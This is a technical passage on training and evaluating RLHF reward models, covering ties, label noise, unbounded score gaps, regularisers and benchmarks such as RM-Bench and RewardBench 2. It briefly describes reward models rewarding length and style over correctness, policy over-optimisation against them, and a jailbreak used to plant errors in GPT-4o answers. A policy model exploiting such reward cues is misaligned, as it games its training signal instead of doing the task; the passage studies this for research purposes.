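If two responses are exactly equal in quality and the annotator has to choose, the label is a coin flip. With many annotators, half the labels would go each way, and the average loss would be

½ log(1 + e^(−d)) + ½ log(1 + e^d)

which is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.693. The model would learn that the responses deserve the same score. With one annotator only one of the two terms is present, and that term keeps falling as the gap grows. Training then pushes towards a strong preference that nobody holds. As *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, a model trained on binary labels can learn the strength of a preference only by generalising from one comparison to another.

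Suppose training widens the score gap between two tied responses to 4. The training loss on that pair drops from 0.693 to 0.018. But a fresh label for the pair is equally likely to favor either response, so the expected loss on it is the average of 0.018 and 4.018, or about 2.02. A model that scored the responses equally would have an expected loss of only 0.693.

How far training goes in this direction depends on which features the network can use to tell the responses apart. If many tied pairs differ in politeness, the more polite response wins half of them, and the updates on that feature largely cancel. A feature that occurs in only one pair, such as a rare name or an odd turn of phrase, has no opposing label to cancel its update. A network with billions of parameters can use many such features to fit the labels, which is memorisation. When the pairs are true ties and the annotators are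 unbiased, memorisation is the only way to predict the training labels better than chance.

Repeated passes over the data make memorisation more likely, and so does the error weight. The weights of easy pairs fall towards zero, but a tie that the model still scores as a tie keeps a weight of 0.5. A clear pair with the wrong label, which the model ranks correctly at a gap of 4, has a weight of 0.982. Late in training, the loss therefore concentrates on ties with essentially random labels, mislabelled pairs and the difficult pairs that are worth learning, and nothing in the loss separates these groups.

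Representation distance partly determines which ties the model memorises. An update can shift the reward gap between two equally good essays in different words considerably towards the random label, but it barely moves the gap between the correct prime-factor program and a copy with a renamed variable. The distance factor that slows learning on the `isPrime` pair therefore also limits how much the model learns from random labels about variable names. A method that amplifies updates on every close pair would amplify this noise along with the useful signal from pairs like `isPrime`.

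If several people label each pair, a developer can train on the share of votes instead of a single winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this, counting a declared tie as half a vote for each response, and then discards pairs with a share of exactly one half. This removes pairs whose winner would be arbitrary, but it also removes direct evidence that two responses deserve the same score. A loss with a separate outcome for ties could use that evidence.

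### Training on pairs sorted by strength

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested what different kinds of pairs contribute to training. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, each with the data in a different order. They took the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses across the ten models as a pair's preference strength. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one provides it, and 0.003 for a pair of nearly interchangeable questions about what sort of running programme the user wanted. For about a quarter of the dataset the strength was below zero, so on average the models preferred the rejected response even though they had trained on the label.

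To check what strength measures, they sorted a validation set by strength and had GPT-4 relabel the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those with strength near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each.

| Part of the training data, from lowest strength | Reward model trained on it alone |
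|---|---|
| Lowest 20% (strength below zero) | Worse than random guessing on the validation set |
| 20–40% (strength near zero) | About 50% accuracy |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than chance, though the strongest tenth was not the best |

Flipping the labels of the lowest 20% of pairs made those pairs useful for training, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. However, the flip also passes on what the ten models had learned from the whole dataset. When a model trained on the strongest 10% of pairs, its training loss fell quickly towards zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning surface patterns.

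The chance-level result for the middle group does not prove that near-ties teach nothing. Validation accuracy measures only whether the model ranks responses in the right order, and near-ties provide the least information about order. The signal in a label that is right with probability a is proportional to 2a − 1, and the number of labels needed to distinguish it from noise is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)². If GPT-4's labels were correct and the errors random, it would take about a hundred pairs with 54.4% correct labels to match one pair with 95.6%. A model trained on a tenth of the dataset could therefore score close to chance even if the labels contained a real signal.

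Strength is also estimated by reward models, so a value near zero may mean that two responses are equally good or that the ten models failed to detect a decisive difference. The `isPrime` programs could well end up in the middle group alongside the questions about running. GPT-4's 54.4% does not establish which explanation is more common, since GPT-4 may also have missed subtle differences. Removing all low-strength pairs would therefore remove some of the most valuable examples along with the pairs whose labels are close to random.

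Wang and colleagues also tracked an ordinary reward model during training. Its accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. Up to that point it predicted those labels better than the models trained on corrected data did, while its accuracy on GPT-4's labels fluctuated. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to noise, which fits the later decline better than the early advantage. Random errors in the training set cannot help a model predict random errors in a separate validation set. If the early advantage was real, the model had learned something that the two sets of human labels share and GPT-4's labels do not, such as a habit of the annotators.

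A more recent study of the same dataset also suggests that its labels reflect more than quality and chance. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the text alone. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They attribute the difficulty to subtle and subjective comparisons. But when they added response length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score and the similarity between prompt and response, the best result rose to 0.84. These features would not have helped to predict labels assigned at random.

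### Error, indifference and disagreement

Annotators may split evenly between two responses because they are all indifferent and choose at random, or because half firmly prefer one response and half the other. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward gap of zero in both cases. This is correct when the annotators are indifferent, but when they disagree it matches none of their preferences, and a model that also received information about the user could do better.

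Asking the same person twice helps tell these cases apart, because an indifferent annotator will switch more often than one with a firm preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) where they had originally called one response only "slightly better", and 74% (34 of 46) for the rest. The annotator model predicts this pattern, and differences in values between people cannot explain it. With only 29 comparisons, though, the 59% is compatible both with pure chance and with no difference from the other group. The study tested its models only on pairs where participants had called one response "much better", so those results exclude the near-ties.

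*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement between annotators may reflect ambiguous wording, personal interpretation or a real plurality of values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels that contradict the recorded order of a pair. It keeps labels that agree on the order but differ in degree, as when one annotator rates the rejected response "normal" and another rates it "bad". This rule makes the training data consistent, but it would treat a sincere minority preference as an error.

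Few datasets make it possible to measure how much label noise comes from each cause. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares different groups of annotators on the same items, so it had to leave out two well-known datasets. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and the version of HelpSteer2 examined in the study contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. The study could use MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowd workers and two from screened experts. It finds large disagreement between such groups on individual items. One of its measures counts only items on which both groups have a clear preference and those preferences are opposite, so that near-ties are not counted as conflicts of opinion.

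## Overfitting and transfer to new prompts and new models

A reward model can memorise random labels, but this doesn't help it with new pairs. It can also do badly on new pairs when every training label is correct. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the model widens reward gaps that already have the right sign, and most of that widening happens on pairs whose responses are very different. If those pairs share a surface feature, such as a longer chosen response, that feature increasingly affects the score of every other response.

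### A loss with no lowest point

If a score head ranks every training pair correctly, w · v is positive for each pair's difference vector v. Doubling w then doubles every reward gap d, which lowers the loss, log(1 + e^(−d)). Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, so no finite w minimises it. For the same reason, an unbeaten competitor has no finite best-fit strength in a Bradley–Terry model.

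Contradictory labels would stop w from growing without limit. If every choice of w misranks at least one pair, scaling up w eventually raises the loss on the misranked pairs by more than it lowers the loss on the others, so the loss is minimised at a finite w. When the backbone trains too, such contradictions are probably rare, because the network can memorise even the random labels of near-ties.

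The gap d grows slowly because the error weight is close to e^(−d) when d is large. Each extra unit of gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. If a model with a frozen backbone trains only on the pair at distance 5 from the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap is about 5.5 after 100 steps, 7.8 after 1,000 and 10.1 after 10,000, although the model has ranked the pair correctly since the first step. In practice, training ends long before that, and many developers also shrink the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay). The size of a gap therefore partly reflects the length and settings of training, as well as how strongly anyone preferred the response.

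### How long an easy pair stays ahead

If the model already ranks the pair at distance 5 correctly, with a gap of d, and the pair at distance 0.5 has a gap of zero, their gradient norms at the score head are 5(1 − σ(d)) and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The easy pair has the larger gradient until its error weight, 1 − σ(d), falls to 0.05. This happens at a gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, where the model gives the pair's label a probability of 0.95.

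If the easy pair's responses are R times as far apart as the close pair's, the crossover is at a gap of ln(2R − 1). The close pair's gap takes even longer to start growing as fast as the easy pair's. The growth rate scales with the square of the distance between responses, so this second crossover is at a gap of ln(2R² − 1).

| Ratio of distances | Easy pair's gap when the gradient norms are equal | Easy pair's gap when both gaps grow equally fast |
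|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 8.5 |

There are also many easy pairs. If a hundred of them have difference vectors in the same direction, their combined gradient exceeds the close pair's until each easy pair's reward gap passes 7.6. The distances also change during training. If one easy pair's distance doubles to 10 while the close pair's stays the same, the reward gap at which the easy pair's gradient falls below the close pair's rises from 2.9 to 3.7.

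This matters because widening an easy pair's gap also changes the scores of other responses. Suppose a backbone's vectors have just two entries, one for length and one for correctness. The easy pair has the difference vector (4, 3), because its chosen response is both longer and more correct. If w starts at zero, training on this pair can move it only along (4, 3). A new pair in which the correct response is the shorter one has the difference vector (−4, 3).

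| Easy pair's gap | New pair's gap | Probability for the new pair's better response | Loss on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | −0.8 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| 10 | −2.8 | 0.06 | 2.86 |

The model ranks the new pair wrongly in both rows, so its accuracy doesn't change, but it has become more confident in the mistake. Validation loss can therefore rise while validation accuracy stays flat, and a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the increase.

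### Earlier accounts of overfitting

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described the danger of unbounded score gaps in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). Developers usually train a policy to maximize its expected score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which measures how far it has moved. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This multiplies the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their scores. If everyone prefers the chosen response, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap. The rejected response then ends up with probability zero however large β is, so the KL penalty fails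 to keep the policy near its starting point.

Small samples can produce the same result even when people disagree, because the labels may all agree by chance. If 80% of annotators would choose the first response, three annotators picked at random will all choose it 51% of the time.

Azar and colleagues aimed this argument mainly at direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They expected separate reward models to be less affected, because in practice their scores never reach the infinite values needed to fit the labels exactly. The argument also gives each response an independent score, so it doesn't account for the distance between representations. When responses share a score head, the score gaps grow very large first for pairs with distant representations, while the gaps for close pairs stay limited by the small distance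 between them. The same reward model can then be overconfident about a refusal and assign nearly even odds to the two `isPrime` programs.

Other researchers found that reusing the data caused overfitting. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022 reports that even a single pass caused overfitting when the comparisons from each ranking were shuffled into one dataset, because each response then appeared in several separate updates. OpenAI solved this by processing all comparisons for a prompt together. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao observed that reward models get worse after the first pass through the data. Their method updates the labels as well as the model, gradually replacing each hard label with a probability that the model predicts.

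Some reward models, however, keep improving after the first pass over the training data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained most of their reward models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The validation loss of these models levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in the third. When the researchers trained all parameters, they stopped after one pass because they considered full training more prone to overfitting.

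Early stopping has a drawback for near-identical pairs, which need many training steps. Extra passes would provide more of those steps but would also give the network more chances to memorise random labels. No study described here measures this trade-off for close pairs.

### New prompts and new authors

Hong and colleagues tested transfer more systematically. Because the head's norm stayed near 1, wider reward gaps had to come from the backbone. The average distance between representations and the spread of those distances both increased during training, and the tail of very large distances grew longer. This pattern would be expected if the responses in easy pairs kept moving apart while those in other pairs stayed close together, but Hong and colleagues did not check which pairs were in the tail.

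They propose that poor transfer is caused mainly by a related quantity, the spread in the lengths of the vectors themselves. A response's score is the head's norm times the vector's length times the cosine of the angle between them, so a long vector can produce an extreme score. Earlier work on image classifiers had similarly linked overconfidence to growth in the size of the outputs.

For the test they used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. A gold reward model called ArmoRM supplied all preference labels. The training set has 51,200 prompts with two of the four responses each. There are four test sets:

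- the other two responses to the training prompts
- responses from the same 17 models to new prompts
- responses from four new models to the training prompts
- responses from the four new models to the new prompts

Hong and colleagues report accuracy for the first set and Kendall's τ for the rest. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table compares the ordinary loss with their own remedy, a sum-to-zero penalty on the scores.

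| Backbone and loss | Same prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, ordinary | 81.3% | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
| Llama 1B, with penalty | 81.3% | 0.620 | 0.525 | 0.521 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ordinary | 84.2% | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 1.5B, with penalty | 84.2% | 0.685 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3B, ordinary | 84.8% | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
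| Llama 3B, with penalty | 84.9% | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 3B, ordinary | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Qwen 3B, with penalty | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

Without ties, accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.7 means that 85% of pairs are in the right order. By this conversion, two of the four ordinary reward models gain slightly in accuracy on new prompts, and the other two lose less than one percentage point. On responses from new models, they lose between 4 and 6 points. When the prompts are also new, they lose at most another half a point.

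Part of that drop may instead occur because the new models' answers are closer in quality, which would make the comparisons harder for any judge. The 17 original models range from the weak Pythia-12B to GPT-4, while the four new ones are all small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. A reward model trained on responses from the new models would show how much of the drop is due to this, but the study has no such control.

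Hong and colleagues also tried three other losses. The first adds terms that push every chosen score up and every rejected score down, which encourages extreme scores. It did worse than the ordinary loss on all four test sets with every backbone. The second divides the gap by the size of the two scores and did even worse. The third, a hinge loss, falls to zero once a gap reaches a fixed margin, so it removes the incentive for unbounded gaps. On responses from new models, it helped both Llama models slightly and hurt both Qwen models. If runaway gaps were the main reason for poor transfer, this loss should have helped more.

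### What the sum-to-zero penalty changes

The penalty is the square of the average score in a batch. With N pairs in the batch and a weight λ, the full loss is

L = L_BT + λm², where m is the mean of all 2N scores

Hong and colleagues say the penalty restrains unusually large scores, and they print a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient doesn't follow from their formula, m², the square of the batch's mean score. Differentiating m² with respect to a response's vector gives a gradient proportional to (m/N)w, which is the same for every response in the batch. Scores of +100 and −100 cancel out and incur no penalty. The printed gradient is correct for a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would restrain large scores.

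As written, the penalty doesn't depend on the reward gap, because each pair contributes only the midpoint of its two scores. Averaged over random batches, it equals the square of the overall mean plus the variance of those midpoints divided by N. It therefore discourages differences in score level between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain. The effect is very weak, because with λ at 0.001 and 128 pairs per batch, the variance has a coefficient below 0.00001 in the loss. Hong and colleagues measured a smaller spread of vector lengths with the penalty, and a range that stayed steadier across the four test sets, but their explanation is doubtful.

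The gains in the table are also small. The penalty adds at most 1.2 points of accuracy when prompts and models are both new, and almost nothing for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A larger test used an eight-billion-parameter Llama backbone and 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork project. RM-Bench sorts its comparisons by style. The correct response is more elaborate than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, has the same style in Normal ones, and is plainer or shorter in Hard ones.

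| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Hong and colleagues conclude from the Hard column that the penalty helps the model to capture subtle differences. The other columns suggest a narrower effect. As λ rises, the difference between Easy and Hard shrinks from 41 points to 26, so the model relies less on style. But accuracy on the Normal comparisons, where style gives no help either way, falls by 1.5 points, and the overall figure stays where it was. The model seems to have become less biased without becoming better at finding errors. (For the ordinary loss, the researchers used Skywork's own published model instead of training one. The nearly identical results at the smallest λ suggest that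 this made little difference.)

They also compared the effective rank of the final-layer vectors on the training data and on RM-Bench. With the ordinary loss, it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With the penalty, it was about 33.5 on both. In their view, the ordinary model had overfitted by representing its training data in too few directions. That would matter for near-identical pairs, because the model can't use a lost direction to distinguish two responses, but the study does not report representation distances for such pairs.

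In reinforcement learning, the clearest effect was again on style. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained against the eight-billion-parameter reward models and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares answers. The policy's answers averaged 1,337 in length with the penalty and 2,180 without it. Its length-corrected win rate was 9.02% with the penalty and 8.41% without it. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the test's 805 prompts, which the abstract reports as a relative increase of 7%. In a smaller experiment, where ArmoRM could serve as the gold reward model, the gold score stalled in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

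### Keeping the backbone a language model

Yang and colleagues started from a different diagnosis. At the beginning of training the score head has random weights, so the gradients it sends back into the backbone are partly arbitrary and can damage features that the language model learned from far more text. Their solution is to keep the original layer that predicts the next word next to the score head. Both layers use the same vectors, and the loss combines their two tasks:

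L = (1 − α)L_BT + αL_text

In the simplest version, L_text is low when the language-model layer gives the chosen response a high probability. The text task has a small weight (α = 0.01), but it penalises the backbone for discarding information needed to produce language.

The table gives accuracy for gemma-2b-it trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback. The other two test sets contain different kinds of prompts and responses.

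| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | Regularised | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
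| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone improved accuracy on familiar data by about 4 points and lowered it on HHH-Alignment by about the same amount. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that this training damaged the model's features, but the evidence is not strong, because there was no such loss on MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons. The regularised model's advantage is more consistent, and in most rows of the table it is larger on unfamiliar data. However, the regularised models also have a two-layer score head instead of a linear one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regularisation.

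Results on the Reasoning category of RewardBench, which contains the `isPrime` pair, depend heavily on that head. With a linear head, the regularised model beat the ordinary one by between 4 and 25 points in all four combinations of backbone and dataset size. With the two-layer head, it fell slightly behind on gemma-2b-it but stayed ahead on the larger Mistral backbone. These scores also vary a good deal. On gemma-2b-it with 40,000 pairs, a linear-head model trained with a slightly different text loss scored 51.2%, against 77.0% for the version above.

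A text loss could plausibly help with near-identical pairs. Predicting what comes next often depends on small details, so the text loss may preserve details in the vectors that the Bradley–Terry loss alone would lose. But Yang and colleagues did not measure whether their method moves such pairs further apart.

They also tested label smoothing, which treats each label as having a 10% chance of being wrong. In its standard form, the loss for every pair is lowest at a finite gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy on the two unfamiliar test sets fell or stayed level. With 40,000, it rose on one and fell on the other. Like the hinge loss, limiting the gaps this way did not reliably improve transfer. However, the formula in the paper mistakenly repeats the same term where the term with the reversed gap should be, which would only multiply the ordinary loss by 0.8. If the code has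 the same error, the experiment did not test bounded gaps.

### Surface cues or memorised noise

Poor transfer has two main explanations. Easy pairs may teach the model surface cues, such as length and formatting, that predict the chosen response in the training data but not elsewhere. The model may also memorise the noisy labels of near-ties. Both can happen in the same run, but they should cause different patterns of failure.

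A memorised label is of no use for any pair outside the training set. Memorisation should therefore hurt about equally on all four of Hong and colleagues' test sets, since none of them repeats a training pair. A surface cue keeps working as long as the responses come from the same writers, and fails when the writers change. The measured pattern fits the second case, with hardly any loss on new prompts and a clear loss on new response models. ArmoRM's labels also contain no random annotator errors, so noise of that kind can't explain the drop. (ArmoRM may still have odd preferences between responses of almost equal quality, which a smaller model would struggle to learn.)

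RM-Bench provides more direct evidence that reward models rely on surface cues. In its Hard comparisons, the incorrect response always has the fancier style. The ordinary Skywork model's accuracy on these was 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing and 41 points lower than on Easy comparisons, which means that style often determined which response it scored higher.

Training on preference labels alone can't prevent this, because a label doesn't show why one response is better. The problem is easiest to see in language models that write a critique of both responses before choosing one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–30% of these models' correct choices followed flawed critiques. A Bradley–Terry reward model writes no critique, so one has to change the style of a response and see whether the score changes.

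*reWordBench* (2025) takes this approach further by transforming the inputs of existing tests and measuring how much accuracy a reward model loses. Models trained to give paraphrases similar scores lost less accuracy than standard ones, even under a transformation quite unlike paraphrasing. The exception was the Safety category, perhaps because the training data had no explicit safety examples. This training addresses pairs that differ in wording but not in quality. However, a model that learns to ignore small changes in wording might also ignore one that breaks the program, as in pairs like `isPrime`. Including such pairs in training as well would guard against this.

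There is also good evidence that label noise does harm. Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in a training set of 20,000 pairs, and over-optimisation became more severe for most of their reward models. It also occurred with the gold model's original labels, so noise was not its only source. They chose the flipped pairs at random, whereas human errors are more common on near-ties. A wrong label on an easy pair moves the parameters much further than one on a near-identical pair, so the experiment probably overstates the damage from ordinary annotator error.

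In the 2024 experiments on preference strength, validation loss also rose when a model was trained only on the strongest pairs, whose labels were mostly reliable. Overall, the evidence suggests that surface cues explain failures on new kinds of responses better than memorised noise does. When a reward model gets worse with repeated passes over human labels, memorised noise is probably the larger cause.

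The connection to near-identical pairs is an inference from these results. The gradient calculations explain why far-apart pairs would dominate training, and the tests show that reward models rely on cues that such pairs often contain. But none of the transfer experiments sorted training pairs by how far apart the two responses were in wording or representation. A direct test would train reward models separately on close and far-apart pairs with equally reliable labels, then compare them on responses from new writers.

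Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, although they studied a different question. They generated responses as a tree, with several continuations branching from the same beginning, and drew preference pairs at random from its endpoints, so many pairs share their opening text. Policies trained with the resulting reward models won 65% of comparisons on average against baselines that included ordinary, independently written responses. Overlap in wording therefore doesn't necessarily harm transfer and may even help it. In their theory, though, the advantage comes from the links that shared text creates across the whole dataset, and two responses that diverge in the first sentence may end up far apart in both wording and representation. The theory also assumes that annotators report how much better one response is, whereas the usual binary label records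 only which one is better.

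## Testing reward models on subtle differences

Most tests of reward models count a comparison as correct if the better response gets the higher score, however small the gap. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how little a correct result can mean with an example in which an eight-billion-parameter reward model scores three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks.

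| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong and longer: the "entanglement" sentence plus a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The correct explanation scores 0.01 higher than the one with a single wrong word, so a test would record a success. But that gap gives the correct answer a Bradley–Terry probability of only 50.25%. The extra clause adds 0.19 to the score, 19 times as much as the right word does, so the longer wrong answer outscores the correct one. The model barely penalises the error and also favours length, and a useful test has to measure these two failures separately.

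### Errors and style in RM-Bench

RM-Bench has 1,327 test items in four categories: Chat, Math, Code and Safety. For Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered factual questions. Liu and colleagues then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, to put factual errors into the answers. Human annotators checked that the original answers were right and that the altered ones were wrong. This left 129 items. (The paper's text says 183, but 129 fits the total of about 1,330 in *AdaJudge* (2026).)

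Each right and wrong response comes in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
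| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Suppose being right adds c to a response's score and the more elaborate style adds s. The reward gap is then c + s in an Easy comparison, c in a Normal one and c − s in a Hard one. In the Schrödinger example, c is 0.01 and s is 0.19, so the gap in the Hard comparison is −0.18. The model would rank that pair correctly if c were above 0.19 or s were below 0.01, with the other value unchanged.

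A reward model can score low on Hard either because it misses errors or because it detects them but gives style more weight. A model that detects no errors and always prefers the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. One that detects every error but gives style even more weight would score 100%, 100% and 0%, so only Normal accuracy distinguishes the two.

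A reward model that prefers plainer responses does better on Hard comparisons whether or not it notices the error. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct apparently had this preference in the 2024 launch results. Its Hard accuracy of 69.4% was by far the best of the top twenty, but its Easy accuracy was only 57.5%. Its Normal accuracy was 67.6%, well below the 74.7% of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the table overall but got only 46.6% on Hard. The sum-to-zero penalty had a similar effect, raising Hard accuracy and lowering Normal accuracy.

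Normal accuracy is an imperfect measure of sensitivity to small errors. In the two detailed styles, the wrong Chat responses are about 16% longer than the right ones, so a preference for length lowers a model's score. The concise versions of right and wrong responses have the same average length, 40 tokens, so comparing them gives the cleanest test in Chat, although a summary may leave out the error. With only 129 items, an accuracy of 70% in a single cell has a standard error of 4 points.

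The other categories contain few near-identical pairs by design. In Math and Code, the right and wrong responses are separate attempts by GPT-4o at the same problem, sorted using answer keys and unit tests. They have similar lengths but may take quite different approaches. Safety mostly pairs a refusal with a compliant answer, the standard example of an easy pair. Safety scores also raise the averages. If Skywork's Normal accuracy on Safety was close to its overall Safety score of 95.7%, its Normal accuracy on the other three categories averaged about 68%.

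A reward model can still miss errors when the influence of style is removed. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger model from Nvidia, scores correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the RM-Bench responses. The correctness scores separated right from wrong responses in Safety, but the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily in Math and Code.

### Planted errors and natural ones

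Each code pair in *RewardBench* (2024), such as the two `isPrime` programs, contains a correct program and a buggy one. When the bug is a one-letter change, the programs have the same length and formatting and almost the same wording, so the pair tests sensitivity to a small error more directly than most of RM-Bench does. RewardBench also has adversarial chat pairs, in which the worse response is meant to look attractive.

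High scores on RewardBench have not carried over to other tests of code. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the reward model ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning category but 53.1% on RM-Bench's Code category. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 94.5% and 49.7%. The tasks differ, and the RM-Bench figures include the Hard comparisons, but developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *RewardBench 2* because scores on the old and new versions agree less closely for other developers' models than for the ones they trained themselves.

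RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In all but one category, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. If the three wrong responses are equally bad, a score of 66% is equivalent to about 85% in a two-way comparison, according to the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four responses.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether the origin of an error matters. For the Factuality category, they collected both natural mistakes and subtle errors that they had instructed a model to include. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong responses were natural. Planted errors may come with signs such as an odd phrase or a claim that doesn't fit its context, which a reward model could detect without knowing the fact. The errors in RM-Bench's Chat category may be easier to detect than natural ones for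 the same reason.

Each prompt in the Precise Instruction Following category includes an extra rule, such as answering without the letter u, and a program checks which responses obey it. The responses contain no deliberately planted errors. All four come from the same language model, so a reward model can't identify the correct one from differences in general quality between models.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, applies this idea on a larger scale. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, argue that deliberately altered responses misrepresent how errors look in practice. They had four language models answer questions from existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction following, with 32 attempts per prompt by the same model. Checkers marked every attempt as right or wrong. Each test pair consists of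 a right and a wrong attempt by the same model, which is close to what a reward model meets when it grades a policy's answers. (PPE also has 16,038 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, but in those the two responses come from different models.)

Natural errors also have confounds, such as length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably scores responses by their length. Its accuracy on the programming questions was 31%, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. A rule that always picked the shorter program would have reached about 69%, higher than all but one of the other 15 models in the launch table. PPE controls for the source of a response, but a surface cue can still raise or lower a model's score.

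### When the score should stay the same

A reward model that reacts strongly to every changed character might catch the bug in the `isPrime` program, but it would also score the correct program very differently if a variable were renamed. Tests of sensitivity to errors therefore need to be paired with tests that change the wording without changing the quality.

The transformed inputs of *reWordBench* can be used to test reward models on subtle differences, since they should preserve either the meaning of a response or the ranking of the two responses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's edits as three families, one of which targets code, mathematics and safety prompts. Models at the top of RewardBench lost a good deal of accuracy even under minor edits. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and only small-scale manual checks confirm that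 they mean the same as the originals. Some of the lost accuracy could come from paraphrases that introduced a real error.

A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly invariant, so testing invariance alone isn't enough. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 also tests whether the model separates right answers from wrong ones. Each of its 102 prompts has many correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers' scores larger than the spread among the correct answers' scores. Because this second condition compares score gaps on the same prompt, the result doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores, which tends to grow with training.

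The same criterion would suit near-identical pairs. For the prime-factor programs, the score gap between the versions with `isPrime(j)` and `isPrime(n)` should be larger than the gap between the correct program and a copy with a renamed variable. A gap of 0.01 would pass an ordinary accuracy test but fail this criterion if renaming the variable changed the score by 0.05.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

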